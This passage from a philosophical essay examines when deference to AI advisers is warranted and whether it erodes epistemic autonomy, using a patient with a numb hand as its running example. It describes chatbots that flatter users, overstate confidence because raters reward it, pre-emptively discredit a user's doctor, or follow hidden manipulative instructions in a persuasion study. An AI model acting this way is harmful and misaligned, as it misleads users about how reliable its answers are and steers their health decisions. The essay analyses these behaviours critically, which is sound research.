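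On a second reading, deference bypasses a person's reasoning when the cue that prompted it was not evidence. A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Diplomas meet this condition where medical schools fail bad students, but compliments do not. This reading therefore distinguishes the neurologist from the flatterer, which the first could not do. But a cue can be good evidence and still move somebody for another reason. If the patient accepts the chatbot's answer because she is too tired to look further, she would have accepted it whether or not the medical society it cited was a good one. A cue can also lose its value without her knowing. If an assured tone is good evidence among doctors but worthless among chatbots, a patient who trusts it in both is reasoning from outdated information, which hardly counts as bypassing her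 reasoning even though she is mistaken.

On the third reading, deference bypasses a person's reasoning if she would have believed the source even had it been unreliable, because her reasoning then played no part in making her belief track the truth. An example from Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* shows the appeal of this reading. A woman assumes that every receipt she finds on the ground was dropped to recommend the shop that issued it. Occasionally, one really was. Even then, Douglas says, she perceives a recommendation but does not recognise one, because she would have seen one there even if nobody had intended it.

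Taken strictly, the third reading counts too much deference as bypassing reasoning, since a perfect forger could fool anybody with a diploma. It becomes reasonable if we consider only realistic ways a source might have been unreliable, and if we count protections outside the patient's own mind. If a medical board strikes off bad neurologists, a patient's trust in her neurologist's diploma depends on the neurologist's reliability even though she never checks it, but this isn't so if anyone can buy a diploma. On this reading, then, deference can bypass her reasoning to a greater or lesser degree, and that degree can change without any change in her mind.

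### Levy's defence of trusting cues

Neil Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) is the best-known defence of cue-based trust. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as putting healthy food at eye level, that steers people without removing options or changing incentives. Levy argues that nudges mostly work by giving people reasons. An option that somebody has made prominent looks like a recommendation, and it is rational to take recommendations into account. He therefore rejects both the critics' complaint that nudges bypass reasoning and the defenders' usual reply that such bypassing is unavoidable.

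These reasons are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what the evidence supports. Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether a scan should go ahead. In one group, 54% ordered it. The other group learned that an emergency doctor had already ordered the scan but that nobody had performed it yet, and 71% let it go ahead rather than cancel it. The researchers called this a bias because they held that only clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about what the clinical information shows. He also argues that people who are tired or distracted are right to rely more on cues, because they are temporarily worse at judging for themselves.

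Levy accepts that some nudges are harmful. A badly chosen default undermines a person's autonomy in the same way a lie does, by giving bad reasons to a mind that is working properly. On his view, a flattering chatbot would give the patient a bad reason rather than bypass her reasoning, and the fault would lie with the chatbot or its developer.

Levy's critics doubt that people respond to cues *as* evidence. Douglas accepts that there is some evidence that they do. In one experiment, people who saw an option presented as the default were more likely to say they had chosen it because the experimenters wanted them to. But people who treat a cue as a recommendation should be sensitive to whether anyone is recommending anything. In an experiment by Kroese and colleagues on food placement, only 3 of 91 participants correctly identified the nudge, and it worked equally well whether or not the experimenters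 disclosed their motives. Douglas adds that Levy's argument may apply too widely. On its most plausible version, he argues, it would also imply that some drugs given without consent "give reasons", although intuitively, giving people such drugs does not treat them as rational.

Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, objects that Levy overintellectualises how people respond to nudges. People often keep a default out of inertia, whatever it recommends. Voters who know little about the candidates pick the one they like, though liking a candidate is no evidence that the candidate is competent. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well when nudged, since many heuristics are good rules and people can drop them when they see a better way. But Parmer worries that designers can exploit this good reasoning for their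 own ends.

In his later book *Bad Beliefs*, Levy extends the defence to people who follow their own community's authorities, even when those authorities are wrong. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, reply with the example of a cult whose leader predicts that the world will end on a certain date. When the date passes, he says it will end in twelve months instead. He still has his charisma and his learned followers, so every cue that made him look like an authority remains. A follower should still stop trusting him, and she can see why without knowing any astronomy. In his reply to a symposium on the book, Levy acknowledged gaps in his account but maintained that people form bad beliefs in a largely rational way.

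Levy seems right that a judgement can be both quick and rational, but his critics are right that this has to be shown separately for each cue. The third reading suggests how. People who stop trusting a cue once they have reason to think it no longer indicates accuracy were treating it as evidence, while those who go on trusting it probably were not.

### Warranted deference and manipulative influence

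Whether the patient's deference is warranted depends on her grounds. She needs good reason to think the chatbot is likely to be right, and no defeater that she has left unanswered. Whether the chatbot's influence is manipulative depends on why it uses the cues it does. An adviser manipulates her if it uses a cue because the cue wins belief, without regard to whether the cue indicates the truth. If chatbots have no intentions, we can ask this about the developer, or about the training that made the behaviour common. The two questions have separate answers, and neither settles whether the diagnosis is true:

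| Case | Is her deference warranted? | Is the influence manipulative? | Is the diagnosis true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest error.** An independent body found the chatbot right in 90% of cases like hers. It says it is 90% confident, and hers is one of the other 10%. | Yes | No | No |
| **Forged report.** The developer faked the independent body's report, and nothing about the forgery looks wrong. | Yes | Yes | No |
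| **Familiar name.** The chatbot warns that nobody has tested it on hands. She believes it because it happens to share her old doctor's name. | No | No | Yes |
| **Flatterer.** The chatbot is usually right about hands, but she knows nothing of its record. She believes it only because it praises her, and the developer kept the praise because praised users accept more answers. | No | Yes | Yes |

The case of the forged report belongs here, even though the chatbot is not in fact an authority for her, because she did everything a careful person without medical training could do. It would be a mistake to blame her for carelessness when she was deceived.

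The flatterer is a harder case, as an example from Grundmann shows. John, a charismatic party leader, has committed a murder, but his party members are too loyal to accept the overwhelming evidence. Alicia, who handles public relations for the court, chooses unflattering pictures of John and tells the story so that he seems unpleasant. Mia, a party member, comes to dislike him and therefore believes he is guilty. Grundmann thinks Mia may *know* he is guilty, even though Alicia has bypassed her reasoning altogether. Alicia knows the truth, wants Mia to believe it, and works systematically and effectively to make that happen, so the whole process, including Alicia's role, could not easily have led Mia to a false belief.

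If Grundmann is right, the patient might know what is wrong with her hand because a reliable chatbot flattered her into believing it. He admits that this follows only on two disputed assumptions: that knowledge requires only belief that is safe from error, and that the relevant method includes the person doing the steering. Many philosophers would say she also needs suitable grounds of her own. Accepting his view would change only the flatterer's entry in the table's second column. It would not change the fact that Alicia manipulated Mia and the developer manipulated the patient.

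Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of harm. By their definition, manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. It causes "outcome harm" only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her. They note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The flatterer would probably escape such a ban as long as its diagnoses were good.

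### How cues come loose from accuracy

This can happen without the developer planning it. Raters who cannot check an answer can only reward it for looking right, so training a model on their judgements strengthens whatever makes its answers look right.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and at first sounds assured mostly when it has good grounds. Raters prefer assured answers, so after training it sounds assured nearly all the time. With invented figures:

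| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in an assured tone | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers in an assured tone | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Share of assured answers that are right | 92% | 80% |
| Share of plain answers that are right | 57% | 80% |

The model is as accurate as before, but its tone no longer indicates how likely an answer is to be correct. A user who had learned from experience to be 92% sure of answers that sounded confident was reasoning well, but the same habit now makes her overconfident.

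Training can make a model more accurate but its mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and raters, and users with similar skills, can spot 12 of its 20 errors. Training penalises those 12, turning six into right answers and the other six into wrong answers that look right. The model now gets 86 questions right, but users miss all 14 of its errors, up from eight before, so checking whether an answer looks right no longer helps them catch errors.

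Sycophancy has the same origin, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. An independent chatbot's agreement would raise the patient's confidence in her own answer from 70% to 95.5%. If the chatbot adopts whichever diagnosis she suggests, her confidence should stay at 70%, because it would have agreed even if she were wrong. She can test for this by suggesting in one conversation that the problem is in her wrist and in another that it is in her neck.

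*CogManip* also has a rule for sycophancy, which counts unrealistic praise or exaggerated empathy as manipulation when the model's private reasoning reveals an "instrumental purpose" behind it. This would catch a model that plans to flatter the patient. But a model that flatters only because raters rewarded flattery may have no such plan, even though the praise has the same effect on her. *CogManip* therefore measures a narrower kind of influence than she has reason to worry about.

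### Reasoning on display

Lack and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the reasoning many chatbots display works as a cue of authority. Steps such as "I initially assumed X, but on reconsidering" resemble a person thinking, so users come to see the system as something that could exercise judgement. Lack and colleagues do not think this resemblance produces deference by itself, since people do not defer to everyone who can think. On their account, users defer because they also believe the machine is more objective and more capable than they are.

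Users often do not even see the full reasoning. A smaller model may have summarised it, or the screen may display only a label such as "analysing" or "evaluating". Such a label would look the same whether the analysis was good or bad, so it is no evidence of quality. Lack and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts. Some of the doctors took this defeater, a reason to doubt the system, as a sign of the system's superiority, concluding that "the model must know something I don't".

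The paper is conceptual and relies on other studies for its claim that such displays change behaviour. One of these, on diagnosing skin conditions, found that explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better. We would expect this if displayed reasoning is an argument for people who can assess it and only a cue for everyone else.

Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the reasons can reveal that a chatbot overlooked something relevant. Links to sources also allow checking, but according to a study that Lack and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them. A link that nobody follows can still be a good sign that an answer is reliable if false citations would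 get the developer into trouble, but otherwise it only makes the answer look reliable.

### Discrediting other sources in advance

The chatbot might also tell the patient, "Your doctor will say it is your neck, but it is your wrist." The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. The speaker mentions contrary evidence before the listener encounters it, in order to weaken its effect. Evidential preemption is different from the preemption view of authority, though the two can work together. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, quotes one of Begby's examples, in which the television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 how President Obama would explain falling wages, and then gave his own explanation.

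Begby thinks such warnings can make it *rational* to discount the later evidence. If I have good reason to trust someone's claim, he argues, I also have good reason to trust her assessment of all the evidence that bears on it, including the evidence she warns me about. And evidence I already expected should change my mind less than evidence that surprises me. This would help explain how sensible people get stuck in cults and echo chambers.

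Butzer replies that the warning is itself evidence of disagreement, and that the listener should take it into account immediately. Suppose the patient is 90% confident in the chatbot's diagnosis and her doctor is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If she believes the chatbot's forecast of what he will say, her confidence should fall to 50% before she sees him. It should stay at 50% when he does blame her neck. Begby is right that the doctor's words should not change her confidence then, but only because the warning should already have lowered it.

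She could reasonably stay at 90% only if she had grounds to think that the doctor would blame her neck whether or not it was the cause. If he blames the neck in 90% of neck cases and also in 60% of wrist cases, his opinion is weak evidence, and she should still be 86% confident that the cause is her wrist. So she needs evidence about the doctor apart from the chatbot's word. The prediction "He will say it is your neck" provides no such evidence, but she can check the claim "He diagnosed your neck without testing your hand."

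In Begby's preferred case, the listener has good reason to trust the first speaker and knows nothing about the second. Butzer answers that even an unknown dissenter provides some evidence, though perhaps not much. Another critic, Thomas Kelly, imagines two experts who each warn against the other, and a listener who tosses a coin to decide whom to hear first. If warnings worked as Begby says, what she should believe would depend on the coin toss. Begby agrees that the warnings fail in that case. A patient may hear from a chatbot first because it is available at three in the morning and her doctor is not. She can also go back to it after her appointment, and it can then explain away the doctor's opinion.

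Lackey describes an American gynaecologist who used his medical position to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor assures a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, the preemption view seems to require her to set aside her own evidence that it is not. Hexsel replies that preemption applies only when a layperson has found out what an authority really believes. This doctor is lying, so the patient has not found that out, and what he has already done gives her plenty of reason to doubt his word.

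The useful point in this reply is that people can assess evidence about a source's honesty without expertise in the source's field. A patient needs no training in gynaecology to judge that a doctor is behaving suspiciously, and the patient with the numb hand needs no neurology to notice that her chatbot changes its diagnosis when she sounds disappointed, or that it warns her against asking anyone else. She should not ignore such signs, however accurate the chatbot is about medicine.

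Hexsel's point about belief is hard to transfer to AI. If chatbots have no beliefs, there is no fact about what a chatbot really thinks, and preemption would have to apply to its outputs. Preemption would then need a separate condition that those outputs reflect the best answer the system could give the user. A system trained for approval may fail this condition without saying anything we would ordinarily call a lie.

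### Facts or perceived authority?

Persuasion experiments, several of which Akbulut and colleagues review, might show whether an AI influences people through their reasoning or bypasses it. In large experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded people mainly by giving responses rich in facts, while tailoring messages to the individual had only small effects. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. These findings seem encouraging at first, because facts ought to persuade people.

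A study participant who is given 20 factual claims in a short conversation can check very few of them. She may weigh their content, or she may take their number as a sign that the AI knows its subject. In the second case she is deferring, and 20 false claims would persuade her nearly as well. To distinguish these cases, researchers could keep the number of claims fixed and vary how many are true, or keep the text fixed and vary whom participants think it comes from.

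Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their agreement with a claim about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, while a control group turned over information cards. Afterwards everyone gave a final rating and had chances to act on it, including with money. The cards were as one-sided as the model, so the studies compared two ways of presenting biased information.

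The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition its instructions told it to use specific manipulative cues, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. It behaved manipulatively when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. However, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds, so counting cues in a transcript is a poor way to estimate their effect. A change of mind is also a poor sign of manipulation, because legitimate persuasion may have produced some of the change. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

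### Measuring the effect of a cue

A more direct test would vary the cue while keeping accuracy fixed, and vary accuracy while keeping the cue fixed. Each participant would get one of four versions of the advice on the same question, right or wrong, in a plain tone or a confident one. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Tone | Followed accurate advice | Followed inaccurate advice | Difference |
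|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Confident | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
| Effect of the confident tone | +25 points | +32 points | −7 points |

The confident tone makes people follow the advice much more, and accuracy then makes little difference to whether they follow it. If researchers assign the versions at random, they can conclude that the tone caused this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point loss of discrimination at the usual standard of significance, they would need about 1,200 independent judgements in each of the four conditions.

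These results would not show that the confident tone harmed anyone. On questions with two possible answers, it would raise participants' accuracy whenever the adviser was right more than about 56% of the time. If the adviser was right 75% of the time, participants would answer 57.5% of questions correctly with the plain tone and about 68% with the confident one. If the adviser was right only half the time, the confident tone would lower their accuracy from 55% to 51.5%.

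Such results also would not show that participants deferred without warrant. The researchers assigned the tone at random, so it was uninformative, but participants could not have known this. They had good reason to follow the confident tone if they were used to a system like the one before approval training, which was right 92% of the time when it sounded assured and 57% of the time when it answered plainly. Researchers should therefore also measure how often the systems participants use in daily life are right in each tone.

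The researchers could then tell half of the participants that a coin toss decided the tone. If the figures for confident advice fell from 85% and 82% to about 60% and 50%, people had been treating the tone as evidence and stopped when they learned that it wasn't. If the figures hardly changed, the tone would be influencing people in some other way, which counts as bypassing on the third reading. Even these results would need careful interpretation, because some participants may not believe what the researchers tell them, and a confident answer may simply be easier to read.

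To tell whether the chatbot manipulates users, researchers have to test the chatbot itself, because an experiment on users cannot show why it sounds confident. They could give it the same symptoms many times and change only whether the user seems inclined to accept the answer. If it sounds more confident with reluctant patients than with willing ones, but its diagnoses are no more accurate, then its tone depends on the patients' reluctance rather than their symptoms.

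## Does justified deference reduce epistemic autonomy?

Suppose the patient's deference is fully warranted. An independent body has tested the chatbot on cases like hers, she has told it about her neck, nothing suggests that it is flattering her, and its diagnosis is right. She may still have lost something by not doing the thinking herself. Philosophers discuss this loss in terms of epistemic autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own beliefs, but they use the term for at least three different ideals.

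The most demanding ideal of autonomy is self-sufficiency, or relying on no one. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that no real person could sensibly pursue it, and Jäger warns against confusing illusions of what Fricker calls "complete epistemic autonomy" with mature self-governance. The patient would violate this ideal even by checking the chatbot's answer in an anatomy textbook. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time, mental capacity or resources to master every subject. All deference falls short of self-sufficiency, but people lose nothing by this because they could never have been self-sufficient.

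A more modest ideal is independent thinking, or working questions out for oneself where one can. People who accept a chatbot's answer for the price of a ball when they could calculate it themselves fall short of this ideal, even if the chatbot is always right. The patient doesn't fall short by deferring about her median nerve, because she can't work that out herself. This ideal needs limits too, since most people can do long division and lose little by using a calculator. Independent thinking matters most when working out the answer is part of the purpose, or when the person will need the ability later.

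The third ideal is managing one's dependence well, which means choosing sources for good reasons, noticing when they fail, and dropping them when they do. Someone could defer on almost every subject and still be autonomous in this sense.

### From self-trust to trust in others

Zagzebski defends a version of this third ideal. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) summarises her argument, which starts from the fact that people cannot step outside their own minds to check whether their beliefs fit the world. For example, a woman who remembers turning off her sprinklers but hears them running will give up the memory, but only because she trusts her hearing. People can only trust that their faculties are generally reliable, use them as well as they can, and resolve any conflicts they find among their memories, perceptions and beliefs. Zagzebski concludes that self-trust comes before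 reasons, because without it nobody could take anything as a reason.

If having certain faculties is enough reason for a person to trust herself, then to be consistent she should also give some trust to other people, who have the same kinds of faculties. She may then carefully judge that one of them is better placed than she is to answer some question. When she believes that person, she is acting on her own judgement about how to reach the truth, so authority and autonomy are compatible.

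The reviewers, Jensen Alex and three co-authors, objected that people can resolve conflicts among their beliefs in ways that lead away from the truth. A father who cannot bear to believe that his son died in a war could resolve the conflict by rejecting every report of the death. Zagzebski replies that he would have to keep inventing reasons to distrust sources he has always trusted. He would be protecting a belief rather than trying to find the truth, so he would not be using his faculties as well as he could.

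The reviewers also raised a problem like Lackey's, about people whose communities share their prejudices. Zagzebski sees this as another reason to trust outsiders, who usually notice a community's biases first. This is good advice, but people are unlikely to take it if their community has taught them that outsiders lie.

Only part of the argument applies to AI. The patient cannot base her trust in a chatbot on its faculties being like hers, so she needs evidence of its track record. With that evidence, she can judge that the chatbot is better placed than she is, as she could with a neurologist. The reply about bias is harder to extend to AI, because a sycophantic chatbot repeats a user's prejudices back to her while seeming to be an outsider.

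Zagzebski's test for a belief is whether it survives careful reflection, now and in the future. This is a good test only while the person can reflect well, and years of deference might weaken that ability even if each instance was reasonable.

### Would a perfectly accurate adviser be enough?

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that AI makes it harder for people to control how they form and revise their beliefs. He adapts an example from Patrick Bondy. Claire grew up in a racist community and believes that white people are superior. She later learns that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to change her mind. Coeckelbergh describes three ways AI could hinder her. Someone could use it to target her with racist propaganda. Search engines and social media could keep her in an epistemic bubble, where she never encounters other views. AI could also make statistics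 the default form of information, so that she sees a correlation between skin colour and success in her society and takes it to confirm her belief.

He also worries about "epistemic laziness". Revising a belief takes more effort than keeping it, and people who can get an answer instantly may stop looking for the reasons behind it.

To separate these problems, we can imagine that Claire uses an adviser that answers every question correctly. If she had been believing propaganda, she was deferring to a source that did not deserve it, and switching to this adviser would fix that. The adviser would help with the bubble only if she asked the right question, such as whether any evidence supports white superiority. It would tell her that none does, but if she only asks about other things, she can keep her belief even though every answer she gets is true.

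The correlation may be real, and nobody has told Claire what causes it, so the mistaken inference is her own and need not involve deference to a false claim. An adviser that answered only her question could leave the mistake in place, while one that also mentioned discrimination would probably correct it. It therefore matters whether the adviser volunteers relevant information as well as whether it is accurate.

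People would still be lazy if an AI adviser were perfectly accurate, and they might become lazier, since a better adviser gives them less reason to look further. Claire would give up her racist belief after asking one question, which is clearly an improvement. But she might not be able to explain why it was false when her family challenged her.

Coeckelbergh relies on a constructed example and does not measure how often AI has these effects. In it, Claire got her belief from people, without AI. He acknowledges that the internet can expand epistemic agency by making information more widely available, and a chatbot that answers questions in private could be the easiest way out of a closed community. His argument is therefore stronger against targeted propaganda and personalised feeds than against deference to a good adviser.

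### Understanding

Claire would lack understanding, which Jäger describes as grasping systematic connections among the parts of a complex whole. It usually involves seeing how much weight each reason for or against a claim deserves. What Jäger calls a "Socratic" authority helps people do this by giving them new reasons and showing them how to rearrange the ones they have.

A chatbot could do something similar for the patient by asking which fingers go numb and whether turning her head brings the numbness on, and then asking which nerve would explain the pattern. She would learn why her neck matters, and if the numbness later spread to her little finger, she would realise that the diagnosis needed another look. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, a "Knowledge-Building Partner" meant to support inquiry without claiming epistemic authority.

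But she still depends on the chatbot to ask the right questions. If it never asks about her neck, it can steer her towards her wrist as effectively as if it had named the wrist, and she may believe she worked it out alone. A Socratic authority need not know the answer, but someone has to supply the facts. The patient knows little about nerves, so she may get the wrong diagnosis even if she reasons perfectly from what she knows.

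Jäger also reports Sarah Wright's argument that preemption may make authorities closed-minded, because those who expect others to set aside their reasons may stop listening to those reasons. A doctor who asks the patient to explain her thinking is more likely to hear about her fall.

The usual reply is that people have always given up some understanding by dividing intellectual labour. Most people who take blood-pressure pills cannot explain how they work, and they would be worse off if they refused to take them until they could. This reply is convincing for a patient who wants to recover and has other things to do, but less so for a medical student, who is studying in order to understand.

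Marchal and colleagues raise a related concern about future AI agents that solve problems before their users have put them into words. People might then lose the habit of noticing what they don't know. The old division of labour between laypeople and experts carried less of this risk, because a patient had to notice that something was wrong before she went to a doctor.

### Skill

Experts who defer to an accurate system may also become worse at working without it. Lange calls this "expertise atrophy" and thinks his rule for deference helps to prevent it, because doctors have to keep watching for defeaters. But if the system rarely fails, doctors will get little practice at correcting it, so the rule may not preserve the skill it requires.

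Studies of colonoscopy provide some evidence. A doctor examines the bowel lining through a camera while an AI tool marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor still judges each mark and looks for growths the tool missed, which is close to what Lange recommends.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced (795 patients) and the three months after (648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of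 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in detection rates was caused by AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the study was not randomised. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

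The results with the tool switched on give another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, but these doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, no better than before they had it. The tool may have helped them little, or they may have paid less attention even when it was on. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall in detection without AI had nothing to do with skill.

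Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI and had 28 years of experience on average, so they probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp (any growth on the lining) of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. For Poland, the last two columns cover the same period.

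| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | With AI off, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so they do not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

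Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some doctors disliked its sound alerts. If they mostly ignored the tool, the trial provides little evidence about what happens to doctors who defer to it.

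The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it. But after about 17 more months of practice, their unaided detection rate was no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it cannot show whether AI slowed their learning. Three of the seven doctors also performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

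One reply, based on the division of labour, is that some skills are not worth keeping. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how AI affects users' control over their lives, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by her own values.

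GPS is an easy case because a ship's crew can see whether they have reached the harbour, even if they can't navigate by the stars. Nobody can see a missed adenoma in this way. Doctors also need their skill to write answer keys for testing AI and to give patients a second opinion. If they lost it, it would be much harder to tell how many growths the AI was missing. The division of labour works better when the people who could check a source's work don't also depend on it.

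### Many people, few advisers

Deference can also make a group less accurate in a way that no individual user would notice. Suppose 101 people want to know whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Alone, each would be right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A chatbot is right 90% of the time, so each of them does better by deferring to it. But without the chatbot, a majority vote would be right more than 99.99% of the time. If they all defer, the majority's answer will always be the chatbot's, which is wrong 10% of the time.

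Real people's errors are never fully independent, so the example exaggerates the loss. A more general calculation shows how it depends on the similarity of their sources. Suppose *n* people each have a probability *p* of being wrong, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*. The variance of the share of people who are wrong is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If 1,000 people are each wrong 10% of the time, on average 100 are wrong, however correlated their errors are. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation is only about 9 people, so around 900 others nearly always have the right answer. If they all use the same chatbot, either nobody is wrong or all 1,000 are. With a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, the standard deviation is about 225 people.

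Marchal and colleagues call this kind of uniformity an epistemic "monoculture". They worry that AI agents trained on overlapping data will favour the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. They also describe how one error could multiply. For example, an agent might report a fictional story about a company's collapse as news, and other agents might repeat it until it seemed to have many sources. Both are predictions, but the correlations between current models' errors make the first plausible.

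People shared errors long before AI. For much of the twentieth century, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and medical textbooks spread this view around the world. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium caused most ulcers. Most doctors did not need to investigate the cause themselves, as long as somebody did.

This reply is right that most people can safely defer, but it assumes that some people will keep checking independently. AI could threaten that checking if researchers and their critics all relied on the same few models. The patient can do almost nothing about this by herself, because refusing to defer would make her own diagnosis less accurate and add only one unreliable opinion. The responsibility belongs more naturally to universities, hospitals and research funders, which can pay some people to work without the models or to test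 them against new evidence.

### How often do users hand over judgement?

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to less accurate beliefs, to value judgements that are not really her own, or to actions that conflict with her values. Deference alone does not count. They consider it common and appropriate, for instance, to treat medical professionals as authorities.

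Transcripts rarely show what users did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives rates of roughly 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal conversations, at about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for health, but less than 1% for software development.

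Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by agreeing with what they already thought, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. An accurate adviser would have disagreed with these users, who were not giving up their own judgement to a better source. Accuracy would help less for users who asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

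These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it except where the human rating was "severe". The ratings also do not distinguish warranted from unwarranted deference. Someone who regularly asks what to do about significant decisions can be rated "moderate" even if she has good reason to trust the advice.

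Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues think this may reveal a weakness in training models on short-term approval, but they acknowledge that many people may simply want to defer.

For some users, independent judgement is not a realistic alternative to deference. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of sampled conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health. Some said they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere, though others may have done so too.

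### What do developers want?

According to the same post, Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, calls for honest guidance that preserves users' autonomy. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to be unusually honest because, as AIs become more capable than people, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them.

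Deference conflicts with autonomy if autonomy means thinking everything through oneself, because people who defer have not done that. The two are compatible if autonomy means managing one's dependence well. In that sense, a patient can rely on Claude about her nerves and remain autonomous, provided she has good grounds for doing so and would stop if those grounds disappeared.

Some people may not want an adviser to put their autonomy first. According to a Lawfare commentary on Anthropic's constitution, many ethical traditions rank family, community or collective harmony above autonomy, and Anthropic admits that its framework is not fully neutral between ethical positions. A patient who wants her family to decide about her treatment might find a chatbot unhelpful if it kept returning the decision to her. But if it told her to do whatever her family said, it would also be choosing between ethical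 positions.

Anthropic has made more measurable progress on sycophancy. It found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which users sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. In tests on difficult real conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic cannot say how much of this improvement the new training caused.

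Users have better grounds to defer to an adviser that flatters them less. That protects them from false beliefs, but it could also mean they practise their own judgement less often. To find out whether Claude preserves users' autonomy, Anthropic would also have to test what they can explain and do without it.

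## What do the criteria imply for medicine, mathematics, factual questions and moral advice?

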